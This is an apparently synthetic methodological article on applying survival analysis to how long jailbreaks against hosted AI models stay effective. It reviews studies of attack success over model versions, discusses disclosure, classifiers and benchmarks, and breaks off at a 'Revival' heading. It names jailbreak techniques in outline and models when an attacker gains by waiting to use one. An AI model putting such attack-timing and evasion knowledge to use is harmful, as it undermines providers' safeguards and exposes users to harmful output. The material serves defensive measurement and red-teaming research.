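# Measuring how long jailbreaks stay effective with survival analysis

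## What the lifetime of a jailbreak is, and the statistics it needs

A jailbreak is a prompt or technique that gets an AI model to do something its safeguards should block, such as giving instructions for making a weapon. The companies that serve models over the internet (providers) can change them at any time, so a jailbreak that works in March may fail in May. Its lifetime is the calendar time from a chosen starting point, such as the day someone reports it, until it stops working. Medical statisticians study similar durations with survival analysis, and much of it applies to jailbreaks. But unlike a patient who has died, a jailbreak that has stopped working can start working again, and researchers can't always tell which version of a model they are testing.

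### What counts as a jailbreak, and what can stop one

In the narrowest sense, a jailbreak is an attack string, which is one exact prompt or template. Strings that use the same technique form an attack family, such as all the prompts that wrap a forbidden request in a fictional story, and two differently worded members of one family are siblings. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, an essay on when attackers should use what they have found, defines the term much more broadly, as any technique for extracting harmful work from a model, including software that splits a harmful task among several AI agents.

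Professional testers care most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a range of malicious requests to a given model. The UK AI Security Institute, the government's testing body, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that it found one in every system it had tested. The speaker in *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says a universal jailbreak lets a user carry a harmful process through many exchanges, rather than just getting the model to say something toxic once.

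People also disagree about whether a given case is a jailbreak. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreign access to Anthropic's newest models after officials reportedly found ways around their safeguards, as Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*. Willison (2026) quoted an objection that the prompts had asked the model to find and fix bugs, which is ordinary defensive work, and that removing this ability would make the model worse at such work. If the objection is right, there was no attack to time, and a later fall in the prompts' success would have meant that the model had become less useful. Researchers therefore have to decide what the safeguards should block before they measure how long a jailbreak lasts.

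Providers defend against jailbreaks in layers. They train the model to refuse malicious requests, run smaller models called classifiers to screen requests and answers and block the harmful ones, and use account controls to detect and ban malicious users. The UK AI Security Institute gives OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment as an example of safety training and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers as an example of real-time monitoring.

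The layers matter for timing because each can change without the others. A provider can replace a classifier overnight and leave the model alone. A ban stops one user while the attack string still works for everybody else, so a tester who loses an account may wrongly conclude that the attack has stopped working. Coverage also differs by subject. The UK AI Security Institute found biological misuse much better defended than most other categories, so the same string can fail for some requests and work for others. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, and the provider cannot patch the downloaded copies. A jailbreak that works on one of those copies will work on it indefinitely, so lifetime is a useful measure only for models that a provider hosts.

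### Why a success rate does not give a lifetime

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its success rate, the chance that a single try gets the blocked content. This rate applies only to one version of a model, on one date, under one way of judging answers. *JailMeter* (2026) re-ran 11 attack methods on 12 models and found that the attacks mostly succeeded less often on the newer ones, so a rate from an old paper is a poor guide to today's model. The judging method matters as much. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) scored the same low-resource-language attacks at 96.0% with keyword matching and at 2.7% with an AI evaluator.

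But even a perfectly measured success rate doesn't show how long a jailbreak will keep working. An attack that succeeds on 80% of tries today may fail completely next week or still work in two years. Relapse rates in cancer trials have the same limitation. *Survival Analysis Part I*, a tutorial by Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), describes a lung cancer trial in which 81.4% of patients relapsed under one treatment and 69.2% under the other. It warns that these figures can mislead because they ignore how long patients stayed well before relapsing.

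Providers need lifetimes to know how long their users remain exposed after a report, and whether a fix has held. Outside testers need them to check providers' claims. According to iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), a Greek news item, a security researcher reported two jailbreaks to Anthropic, which marked them "resolved". The researcher later tried one of them, called Inception, and says the same prompts still worked on Anthropic's model Claude. This account is second-hand and gives only one side. Even if it is accurate, it doesn't show whether the fix never worked, a later update undid it, or the researcher reached a version of the model that lacked it. Inception also has more than one lifetime to measure, because CERT/CC, a body that records software vulnerabilities, lists it as affecting several providers with the same syntax.

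The speed and quality of a fix can decide whether regulators let a model stay on the market. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* that a senior US official blamed the June export controls on Anthropic's reaction to the government's concerns. The Commerce Department lifted the controls at the end of that month after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). An official deciding on such controls would want to know whether a reported bypass has stopped working and whether the fix will last.

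### Survival, hazard and half-life

Let T be the lifetime of an attack picked at random from some group. The survival function,

S(t) = P(T > t),

is the share of attacks still working after time t. It starts at 1 and can only fall. The hazard h(t) is the rate at which attacks that still work die: an attack alive at time t dies within the next short interval Δ with a probability of about h(t) × Δ. Each function determines the other, through

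S(t) = exp(−H(t)),

where H(t) is the area under the hazard curve from 0 to t. The hazard is the more useful of the two for anyone facing an attack that has already lasted ten weeks, because it leaves out the attacks that died earlier.

The half-life, or median lifetime, is the time at which S(t) reaches one half. Clark and colleagues note that researchers seldom use the mean because survival data typically contain many early events and a few very late ones.

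The simplest case is a constant hazard h. Then S(t) = exp(−ht), the half-life is ln 2 / h, or about 0.693 / h, and the mean lifetime is 1 / h. With an invented hazard of 0.10 per week, the half-life is 6.9 weeks, and 67% of the attacks still work after 4 weeks, 30% after 12 weeks and 7% after 26 weeks. An attack's age doesn't affect how much longer it is likely to last, so one that has survived half a year still has a half-life of 6.9 weeks, the same as a new one.

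Real jailbreaks probably do not have a constant hazard. Providers ship updates on particular days, so the hazard should jump on those days and stay low in between. A group of attacks with different hazards will also show a falling hazard overall, even if each attack's own hazard is constant, because the attacks with high hazards tend to stop working first. The constant case is still worth knowing because people rely on it whenever they quote a half-life.

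The essay on attackers' timing does so. It supposes that a jailbreak's chance of still working halves every L months, and that a working jailbreak gains one unit of value each time the capabilities of AI models double, which takes τ months. An attacker who waits Δ months can then expect a value of

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/L) × (1 + Δ/τ).

Setting the derivative to zero gives a best wait of L / ln 2 − τ, or zero if that is negative. L / ln 2 is the mean lifetime, so an attacker gains by waiting only when a jailbreak's mean lifetime exceeds the doubling time, τ. The essay takes a doubling time of about 4.3 months from METR, an organisation that measures the length of the tasks AI can complete. With that doubling time, an attacker should use the invented jailbreak above at once, because its mean lifetime is only 10 weeks. For a jailbreak with a half-life of a year, the best wait is 13 months.

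L is the weak point, because the essay itself argues that using a jailbreak makes it easier to discover and patch. A secret attack should therefore stay effective longer than a published one, so lifetimes measured on published attacks are a poor guide to the lifetimes of attacks that someone is keeping secret for later use.

### Incomplete records

A probe is one scheduled test, made of several tries on the same day. An attack is right-censored if it still works when the study ends. After 12 weeks of testing, we know only that its lifetime exceeds 12 weeks. An attack is interval-censored if we know only that it stopped working between two probes, for example because it worked on 1 May but not on 15 May. *A Bayesian Survival Analysis on Long COVID and Non-Long COVID Patients* uses the terms in these standard senses, but Clark and colleagues use "interval-censored" more loosely, for people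 who come in and out of observation.

Left truncation is harder to notice because it leaves no trace in the data. If a provider patched an attack in its first week, before the study began collecting data, that attack is missing from the dataset. *Early emergence increases survival of tree seedlings in Central European temperate forests* has the same problem, since its records omit any seedling that sprouted and died before the study started. The seedlings were surveyed about every two weeks in the first growing season, so a death could be dated only to the gap between two surveys.

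At the invented hazard of 0.10 per week, the true mean lifetime is 10 weeks, but careless handling of the data can give a very different estimate. Someone who follows new attacks for 12 weeks and averages only those that stopped working gets 4.8 weeks. Someone who collects only attacks that have already lasted 4 weeks, follows them until they all stop working, and counts from discovery gets 14 weeks. The first error lowers the estimate and the second raises it, but they won't necessarily cancel.

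The standard methods for right-censored data also require that censoring carry no information about what would have happened next. Jailbreak studies can easily violate this condition. If a provider is quickest to ban the testers whose attacks work best, the records of the strongest attacks end early, and the attacks still under observation are weaker on average than all the attacks that still work.

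### Two clocks

"Time" has two meanings in this field, and confusing them reverses the conclusions. One is the number of tries until an attack first succeeds. Topol (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Safety Degradation Under Repeated Attacks Using Survival Analysis*, repeated each harmful prompt word for word until the model complied or ten tries had failed. T is the number of the first successful try, and a prompt that failed ten times is right-censored. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses the same mathematics but counts the different strategies an attacker tries before one works. The expert time that the UK AI Security Institute needed to find a universal jailbreak, 10 minutes for one system and over seven hours for another, is also a time to first success.

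The other clock measures calendar time, starting with an attack that already works. It measures how long the attack keeps working, whereas the first clock measures how long the model resists.

| | Tries until first success | Calendar time until a working attack fails |
|---|---|---|
| What survives | The model's resistance | The attack |
| The "death" | A jailbreak succeeds | The jailbreak stops working |
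| Right-censored | The model resisted every try | The attack still works at the last probe |
| A high survival curve | Good for the provider | Bad for the provider |

The success rate p connects the two clocks. If every try is independent and succeeds with probability p, a model resists n tries in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The calendar clock tracks p over time as the provider makes changes. On this clock, an attack dies when p falls below a threshold fixed in advance and stays there.

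An attack that is dead in this sense can still do harm. Suppose the threshold is 10% and an update cuts p from 60% to 2%. The attack now counts as dead, but someone who tries it 100 times still has an 87% chance of at least one success.

### Four difficulties and a question

A jailbreak's lifetime in calendar time is hard to measure from outside the provider. Providers make silent updates, which are unannounced changes to a served model or its safeguards, so a tester who sees an attack stop working often cannot tell why. Models also usually sample their words at random, so the same prompt can succeed and then fail a minute later. An attack with a 30% success rate will fail five times in a row about one time in six, so a short run of failures does not prove that the attack has stopped working.

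Many providers may also use A/B serving, which sends different users or requests to different versions of a model at the same time. An attack can then work on one version and fail on another, so a tester whose requests switch between them will see it stop working and start again even though nobody has changed anything. The records are also incomplete in all the ways described above, and they omit undisclosed attacks entirely.

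A finding that a reported jailbreak string stopped working within a week doesn't show whether the provider stopped the technique or only that wording. Suppose two providers receive the same report, and the string stops working on the same day at both. One provider added the exact wording to a blocklist, which leaves variants of the jailbreak working. The other built a general defence that also stops attacks it has never seen, whether or not they are variants of the reported one. The string's survival curve is the same in both cases. To tell them apart, a tester has to try wordings that nobody has reported.

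## What has been measured so far

Most published survival analyses of jailbreaks count attempts. Some researchers have recorded data on jailbreaks over calendar time, but for other purposes, and most of these records cover only two or three dates or versions.

### Counting tries until the first success

Topol took 60 prompts from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, with 20 each on misinformation, illegal activities and general harm. Topol tested them on three small open-weight models running on a laptop, trying each prompt up to ten times and starting a fresh conversation each time. A larger model, Llama 3.1 70B, judged the answers. It had agreed with human labels on 76.5% of a separate set of 749 cases.

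Topol drew the survival curves with the Kaplan–Meier estimator, the standard method for right-censored data:

Ŝ(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) × (1 − d₂/n₂) × … × (1 − dₜ/nₜ).

Here nᵢ is the number of prompts that have not succeeded before try i, and dᵢ is the number that succeed on try i. After ten tries, 90% of the prompts had still not succeeded against Llama 3.2, compared with 48% against Phi-3 Mini and 93% against Qwen3. The gap between Phi-3 Mini and the other two models was far too large to be chance, but there was no detectable difference between Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.

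Every prompt that failed got exactly ten tries, so the Kaplan–Meier estimate of survival at try ten is just one minus the ordinary success rate. The estimator would be more useful in a calendar study, where observation ends at different times for different attacks. Here, the curve shows how the successes were spread across tries. Against Phi-3 Mini, 43% of the prompts had succeeded by try five, and only another 9% did so in the next five tries.

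Topol reports a median time to jailbreak of 2 tries for Llama, 2 for Phi-3 Mini and 6 for Qwen, but these don't appear to be survival medians. A survival median is the try by which half of all prompts have succeeded. Llama and Qwen never reached one, since at least 90% of prompts were still failing at try ten. For Phi-3 Mini, 57% were still failing after five tries, so its median must lie between 6 and 10. The reported figures look like medians among the successful prompts alone. The same error turned a mean lifetime of 10 weeks into 4.8 in the invented example above, and here it makes Llama look as weak as Phi-3 Mini.

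### A falling hazard without any change in the model

When time is counted in tries, the hazard at a given try is the chance that a prompt succeeds on that try after failing on all the earlier ones. For Phi-3 Mini, the hazard fell over successive tries. Topol describes the first six tries as a period when the model's guardrails weaken, and suggests closer monitoring or resetting the conversation during that period.

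But every try already began in a fresh conversation. Nothing carried over from one try to the next and the model's weights stayed the same, so a given prompt had the same chance of success, p, on the sixth try as on the first. The number of tries then follows a geometric distribution,

P(T = t) = (1 − p)^(t−1) × p,

and its hazard is p at every try. The hazard of the whole group falls for the reason given earlier: the prompts with a high p drop out first.

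Suppose that half the prompts succeed with probability 0.5 per try and the other half with probability 0.01.

| Try | Easy prompts among those still failing | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.255 |
| 2 | 34% | 0.174 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.110 |
| 4 | 11% | 0.066 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.040 |

The pooled hazard drops by more than four fifths over five tries, although each prompt's own chance of success stays the same. After ten tries, 45% of these imaginary prompts would still not have succeeded, close to the 48% for Phi-3 Mini. Topol's results by category also suggest a mixture, since 80% of the misinformation prompts succeeded against Phi-3 Mini within ten tries, but only 25% of those on illegal activities did.

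Every conversation in the experiment was a single exchange, so the data are no evidence that Phi-3 Mini has a weak period, and resetting the conversation could not have helped. The data also don't support Topol's suggestion that a model with a falling hazard may suit brief, monitored use while one with a low, steady hazard suits long-running applications.

Because of the same sorting, a lower weekly death rate among old jailbreaks would not show that the provider had lost interest in them.

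### Other measures on the same clock

Ten tries cannot reveal a failure that happens once in a million. Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, therefore give up on estimating T for each prompt and compute a lower bound, L. For a new prompt x, the aim is that

P(T ≥ L(x)) ≥ 90%,

or whatever level the user chooses. If the bound for some prompt is 200, a user can be fairly confident that the first unsafe answer won't come before the 200th try.

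They train a model to predict from a prompt's text how many tries it will take to get an unsafe answer. These predictions can be badly wrong, so they check them on prompts held back from training. They sample answers to these prompts, estimate how often an unsafe one arrives before the predicted bound, and adjust the bounds until that share is at most 10%. To save money, they give each of these prompts either enough tries to check its bound or none, because stopping partway usually wouldn't show whether the bound holds. Prompts that were less likely to be selected for testing count for more in the estimate.

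In their main test, Davidov and colleagues generated about 30 million answers with a one-billion-parameter model, and the bounds held at close to the 90% target. The prompts were the first halves of ordinary sentences and the event was a toxic completion, so this was not a test of jailbreaks. The guarantee also holds only if new prompts resemble the ones used for checking, and it applies only to the model that produced the answers, so a silent update would void it. In calendar studies too, the tester has to decide how long to follow each prompt without looking at the answers, which rules out dropping an attack after a few failures.

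*Helpful to a Fault* has a simpler remedy for medians that a study never reaches. Its clock counts attack plans, up to ten for each harmful request, against AI agents that can use tools. If D(s) is the share of requests for which one of the first s plans has succeeded, then Restricted Mean Jailbreak Discovery is

RMJD = D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10).

Suppose two agents both fail on 60% of the requests within ten plans. The score is 6.0 if the first plan is always the one that works, and 0.6 if the tenth always is. The ordinary success rate is 60% in both cases.

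The counterpart for lifetimes is the area under S(t) over a fixed period. At the invented hazard of 0.10 per week, a jailbreak works for an average of 7.0 of its first 12 weeks. A 12-week study can estimate that number without assuming anything about what happens afterwards, even if most jailbreaks still work when it ends.

*Helpful to a Fault* also deals with the mixture problem by comparing languages only within the same harmful request. With the agent Qwen3-Next, the hazard for a plan in Telugu was 0.44 to 0.74 times that for one in English (95% confidence interval). This difference seems to have arisen mainly because the agent used its tools badly in some languages and did not finish the harmful task, so it isn't clear evidence of better safeguards.

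*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) uses a larger dataset, with 36,951 conversation turns across nine models, but it measures the time to a model's first wrong answer rather than to a jailbreak. Each model first answered an academic question correctly, then received up to eight follow-ups that pressed it to change its answer, for example by citing experts or appealing to emotion.

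The turns belonged to one conversation, so here the hazard could change as the exchange went on. Li and colleagues found that an abrupt shift in meaning from one user prompt to the next sharply raised the risk of a wrong answer, while a large total of earlier shifts was associated with a lower risk. They suggest that the models adapt, but a model that has held its answer through several abrupt shifts may also have been less likely to change it from the start. The effects of these shifts also varied from turn to turn, which violates the main assumption of Cox regression, the usual way to relate a hazard to its causes. Anyone who models the effect of updates on jailbreaks should check for the same problem.

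### Records over calendar time

The cleanest before-and-after comparison of a jailbreak dates from 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, put 100 sensitive questions to the March and June versions of two OpenAI models, with and without a role-play attack known as AIM. It was then the attack with the most votes on JailbreakChat, a website that collected jailbreaks. The researchers labelled the answers to the plain questions by hand. The share of questions that each version answered directly was:

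| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, question alone | 21% | 5% |
| GPT-4, with the attack | 78% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5, question alone | 2% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5, with the attack | 100% | 96% |

The attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 78% to 31%, which is much too large a drop to be due to chance. Whether the drop counts as a death depends on how low the success rate must fall before an attack is considered dead. If the threshold is 50%, the attack died on GPT-4 at some point between the two versions and survived on GPT-3.5. If it is 10%, the attack survived on both models. Data from only two versions cannot show whether the success rate fell in one step or several, or whether it stayed down after June.

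These results also can't show that OpenAI responded to this attack in particular. GPT-4 had become more reluctant to answer in general. Chen and colleagues found that its response rate to opinion poll questions fell from 97.6% to 22.1% over the same period, and they think the June update probably contained a stronger safety layer. Such a general change could have weakened the attack even if OpenAI had never seen it.

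March and June are the dates of the versions. OpenAI still offered both to developers when the researchers were writing, so a developer who stayed on the March version could keep using the attack at its old success rate.

The published figure that most resembles a jailbreak's lifetime is 240 days. In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts posted between December 2022 and December 2023. Five reached a 95% success rate on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the earliest of these had "persisted online for over 240 days".

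The 240 days are how long the prompt's text was online. A post does not disappear when a provider patches the model, and a prompt can stop working and start again while the post stays up. JailbreakChat, one of the sources, stopped updating after May 2023, so a prompt's presence there later that year was no sign that it still worked. The 240 days also come from the oldest of five unusually effective prompts, so they are a poor guide to the other 1,400. Shen and colleagues did test prompts on a later ChatGPT release, and reworded some of them, but tests at single points in time are better evidence about the effect of patches than about how long prompts keep working.

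*Robustness Over Time* (Liu, Cong and colleagues, 2026) tested many more model versions, from OpenAI's GPT, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families, against three automated methods that write jailbreaks. Resistance did not rise steadily from version to version. Among the GPT-3.5 versions, the one from November 2023 resisted best, and the next one, from January 2024, was weaker. Among the four GPT-4 versions, the one from January 2024 resisted all three methods best, but the next version was the weakest against one of them.

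These reversals matter for how death is defined. A tester who declared an attack dead in November 2023, because it failed on the newest GPT-3.5, might have seen it work again two months later. We can't tell from the data how often that happens to a particular string, because some of the automated methods revise their prompts in response to the target's answers, so different model versions may have been tested with different wordings.

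The November version also shows how a low jailbreak success rate can mislead. Liu and colleagues separately tested the models on classifying the sentiment of ordinary sentences. The November version scored 0.189, compared with 0.874 for the version before it and 0.742 for the one after, and it often ignored the required answer format. The researchers suspect that new safety systems impaired its other abilities, but a model that follows instructions badly may also fail to follow the instructions in a jailbreak.

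Liu and colleagues also ran tests every week from late January 2024, the kind of schedule a study of lifetimes needs. They didn't have time to run every attack weekly, so the series covered only misclassification, in which small changes to a text lead the model to label it wrongly. For GPT-3.5, the results shifted between 12 and 19 February 2024 (the paper prints 2023, evidently a slip). According to OpenAI's release notes, "gpt-3.5-turbo" began to point to a newer version on 16 February. The weekly tests therefore dated a real change to the correct week, and could presumably do the same for an unannounced one. The closest equivalent for jailbreaks is a biweekly series in JailbreakRadar, a comparison of attack methods.

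### A catalogue of known attacks

The company 0DIN pays researchers for jailbreaks and keeps a catalogue of them. 0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports how many of these known attacks worked on three successive Anthropic models, with 130 working on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Claude Opus 4.8 and 11 on Claude Fable 5. These counts are close to a survival record because 0DIN says it runs the entire catalogue against every new model on release.

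The size of the catalogue is missing, so nobody can turn the counts into success rates or tell whether the attacks were the same each time. If the 91 attacks were all among the earlier 130, then 70% survived the change from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8. If only 60 of the earlier attacks still worked and 0DIN had added 31 new working ones in between, the count would still be 91, but the survival rate would be 46%.

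The last count is also incomplete. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 during testing because of the export controls of June 2026, so Hall calls 11 a minimum. The article does not give the number of tries per attack, and an attack that works on one try in ten could easily drop out of the count by chance.

Such a catalogue also has a selection problem, because researchers presumably submit jailbreaks that work on the models available at the time. It therefore fills up with attacks that have already worked on older models, and a new model will tend to look stronger than its predecessors even if fresh attacks would break all of them equally often. A fall as steep as the one from 130 to 11 probably reflects better safeguards to some extent, but the counts cannot show how much.

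0DIN's article also advertises its scanner, and the company gains if customers believe that every model remains breakable. That is a reason for caution about Hall's prediction that the count for Fable 5 would rise, but less of a reason to doubt the reported decline, which Hall credits to Anthropic.

### When the attacks or the judge change

Large benchmarks seem a natural source of trends because their publishers periodically release new versions. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, published by the industry consortium MLCommons, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) sent 264 hazardous prompts to eight open-weight models, first unaltered and then rewritten with jailbreak techniques. Across the 11 attacks they scored, the share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They call this 7.57-percentage-point difference the average Resilience Gap.

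Comparing each prompt with its rewritten form is a good way to separate the effect of the attacks from that of the underlying requests, but it doesn't make scores comparable between editions. MLCommons keeps the specific attacks secret so that developers cannot train against them. For version 1.1, it plans to widen attack coverage, improve the evaluator and change how it chooses models, and any of these changes could alter the scores.

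In an invented example, a benchmark has ten attacks. Five succeed on 40% of tries and five have stopped working, so the average success rate is 20%. For the next edition, the publisher replaces the five that stopped working with new attacks that also succeed on 40% of tries. The average doubles to 40%, although the model is the same and no attack has become more effective. Replacing attacks that no longer work is sensible for a benchmark meant to represent current threats, but it removes the cases that a study of attack lifetimes has to record.

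*JailMeter* avoids this problem by testing all of its models with the same methods and the same 60 malicious questions. However, its time axis is each model's release date, so the falling success rates mentioned earlier describe differences between models, not how well an attack keeps working on one service as it changes. Safeguards also don't account for all the low rates, because smaller models often failed to follow complicated jailbreaks and produced answers of no use to an attacker.

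A more worrying result for anyone timing jailbreaks is that automatic judges can disagree widely about which ones succeeded. *JailMeter* compared judging methods on 330 human-labelled answers, after removing the obvious refusals. People had labelled 73 of the answers as successful jailbreaks. The method from Shen and colleagues identified none of these, while the one from JailbreakRadar found 72 but marked 305 answers as successes in all. The test was deliberately hard and used a strict definition of success, so the methods probably agree more on everyday data. Even so, a tester who switched judges halfway through a study could record many jailbreaks as having stopped working, or started working again, on a day when the provider changed nothing.

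### What a record of lifetimes would need

A study that measured lifetimes directly would send the same attack strings to the same hosted model at regular intervals, define in advance when an attack counts as dead, and treat attacks still working at the end as right-censored observations. None of the studies above does all of this, and none sets a rule for when a working attack has died. Chen and colleagues used one attack throughout but tested only two versions. Liu and colleagues probed weekly, but not with jailbreaks. Topol and *Helpful to a Fault* handle censoring properly in their survival curves, but those curves measure survival in number of tries.

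Testing 100 attack strings with ten tries each, every week for a year, would take 52,000 answers per model. Davidov and colleagues generated several hundred times as many, though from a small model on which each answer costs far less. Judging the answers consistently for a year would be harder than generating them, and getting permission may be harder still. Maple and colleagues left out closed models partly because the terms of service of hosted systems may prohibit adversarial testing. Hosted systems are the only ones on which a jailbreak's lifetime depends on the provider.

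## Defining the attack, its death and the clock

Two testers can follow the same jailbreak for the same 12 weeks and report very different lifetimes without either making a mistake, because they defined the attack or its death differently. A tester who chooses the definitions after seeing the results can also pick whichever lifetime looks best. The choices below therefore belong in a written protocol before the first probe.

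### The unit

A tester can measure the survival time of a single attack string, a family of attacks, or a procedure that writes new prompts for each probe. The hypothetical record below covers one technique against one model.

| Success rate in week | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported string | 70% | 65% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Sibling A | 60% | 60% | 55% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
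| Sibling B | 50% | 55% | 50% | 45% | 50% | 0% | 5% |
| Fresh prompts | 65% | 60% | 50% | 50% | 45% | 40% | 40% |

With a threshold of 10%, the reported string died between weeks 2 and 4. If the family counts as alive while any of its three strings works, it died between weeks 8 and 10. The procedure still works in week 12, so its lifetime is right-censored. It has lasted at least eight weeks longer than the reported string.

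Under this rule a family lives as long as its longest-lived string, so adding siblings can lengthen its life but never shorten it. The protocol therefore has to fix the number of siblings and the rule for membership in advance. Shen and colleagues sorted their prompts into 131 groups by the number of character changes needed to turn one prompt into another. This method is easy to apply and repeatable, but it would put a translated prompt in a different group from the original even though the technique is the same. From each of the 11 largest groups they tested the earliest prompt, the latest, the most typical and two random ones, which is a sensible way to choose siblings.

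Their results suggest that the choice of unit matters. The 55 prompts succeeded on 68.5% of tries against the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, 67.1% against the June version and 10.3% against the November version, with 39 of them below 10% in November. The best prompt still succeeded on 47.7% of tries against the November version, and the highest rate rose to 85.7% when a tenth of the words had typos. The November version also refused to add 1 and 1 when the question came with one of the failed prompts, so the new safeguard was probably reacting to the prompts' wording rather than to the harmful requests.

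FAR.AI's unit of analysis is a search procedure. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates how much an attacker must spend to find a reliable jailbreak. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted the attack. Such a procedure dies when it can no longer find a working prompt within a fixed budget. The tester has to freeze both the procedure and the budget, because a better attacking model could keep finding working prompts even as the defences improve.

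### The event

Suppose an attack succeeds on 20% of tries and the provider changes nothing for 12 weeks. A tester tries it ten times every week. If the tries are independent, the chance of wrongly recording a death depends heavily on the rule:

| Rule for death | Chance of a false death in 12 weeks |
|---|---|
| One refusal | Almost 100% |
| No success in ten tries | 74% |
| Success rate under 10% on two successive probes | 11% |

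With ten tries, a rate under 10% means no successes, so the last rule does better only because it requires a second week without a success. "No success in n tries" also makes the lifetime depend on how many tries the tester makes. An attack whose success rate has fallen to 2% would usually look dead to a tester who makes ten tries and alive to one who makes 100. A threshold on the rate avoids this, provided that each probe has enough tries to estimate the rate.

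A threshold of 10% will be too high for some models. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, publishes the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards. In November 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* listed Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 5.7% for chemical weapons and 6.2% for biological weapons. These are averages, so some attacks presumably do much better, but an average attack would count as dead at the first probe. Against well-defended models, a tester could instead set the threshold at half the attack's starting success rate.

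The harmful requests must stay the same throughout, and the model must refuse them when asked plainly. Shen and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of questions about political lobbying without a jailbreak and 89.6% with one, so those questions could not have shown that a patch had ended the jailbreak. On illegal activity, the jailbreak raised the rate from 5.3% to 51.7%, so a patch could lower it measurably. Repeating the plain requests at every probe shows whether the model's general willingness to answer has changed.

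An attack can also die for one subject and keep working for another, because providers may build a classifier for a single kind of misuse. Testers therefore need to measure its lifetime separately for each subject. Suppose an attack succeeds on 80% of requests about hacking and 80% of requests about biology, with equal numbers of each. A new hacking classifier then cuts success on the hacking requests to zero. The average is still 40%, so a tester who combines the subjects would record no death.

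A patch may make a model's answers worse without making it refuse, so a study needs a rule for partial and useless answers. Researchers disagree about which answers count as successes. *JailMeter* lists studies that count any answer without certain refusal phrases, and others that score harmfulness or breaches of a company's safety policy. Its own test requires a complete, clear and on-topic answer. Shen and colleagues count an answer as a failure if it describes a harmful thing without giving the steps. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* awards points for specific content and accepts a jailbreak for payment if it scores 70% or more.

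A cut-off like 0DIN's is easy to apply consistently, but a small change in a model's style could move many answers from 72% to 68% and appear to kill an attack. The scores are worth keeping along with the verdicts, so that others can recalculate the lifetimes under a different rule.

### The start

The starting point depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Clock starts at | Question it answers | Main weakness |
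|---|---|---|
| Discovery | How long can an attacker use a new find? | Often only the finder knows the date |
| First public posting | How long can anyone copy the attack? | Misses earlier private use |
| Report to the provider | How quickly does the provider fix a known attack? | Covers only reported attacks |
| Model release | How long is a new model open to existing attacks? | Leaves out attacks found later |

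The gap between private and public use can be long. Shen and colleagues traced a group of prompts they call "Anarchy", which began on the chat platform Discord. The prompts took 109 days to reach prompt-collection websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, apparently because users had asked one another not to post them publicly. A study that searched only Reddit would have started the clock almost five months late.

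The date of a report is clearer, but only if the provider has a proper way to receive reports. Gleave writes in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only frontier developers with any concrete route for reporting jailbreaks, and that labs decide for themselves how soon to update their safeguards. For other companies, the protocol has to define what counts as a report, such as an email that an employee has acknowledged.

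For attacks that are older than the model, the natural time to start the clock is the model's release. Hall says the 11 known jailbreaks that worked on Claude Fable 5 did so on its first day.

Fable 5 also shows why a protocol needs a rule for periods when a model is unavailable. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released the model on 9 June, suspended access on 12 June because of the export controls, and restored it on 1 July. Amazon researchers had reported the bypass that prompted the controls, and Anthropic restored access with a new classifier that it says blocks the bypass in over 99% of cases. The bypass lasted at most 22 days from the model's release, but the model was offline for 19 of them. A study of how long users were exposed should stop the clock during such a gap, while a study of how long the provider took to fix the problem should keep it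 running.

### The target

A dated snapshot, such as OpenAI's "gpt-3.5-turbo-0301", is a version that the provider promises to keep fixed. If an attack dies on a snapshot, the provider probably changed the safeguards around the model. Other names always point to the newest version, so lifetimes measured on them include the effect of model updates. A consumer product, such as a chatbot app, is closest to what ordinary users face, but it may add hidden instructions and account checks that make a death harder to explain.

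When a provider replaces a model, what it means for an attack to "still work" depends on whether the target is a model name or a dated snapshot. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public jailbreak written for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro worked unchanged on the new model. That jailbreak would have one uninterrupted lifetime if the target were a name that moved from the old model to the new one, but two separate lifetimes if the targets were dated snapshots. If the provider retires the old snapshot while the attack still works on it, the first of those two lifetimes is right-censored.

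A model's name is sometimes not enough to identify the target of an attack. When Fable 5 returned in July, it had the same name but a different classifier. Anthropic also passes blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user. Anthropic had found in its own tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same software vulnerabilities that Fable 5 identified in Amazon's report. The reported technique could therefore be dead on Fable 5 while some users still got similar help from Opus 4.8. A study of Fable 5's safeguards should count an answer from the fallback model as a failure of the attack, but a study of the whole product should count it as a success if it meets the standard for a harmful answer.

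### Revival

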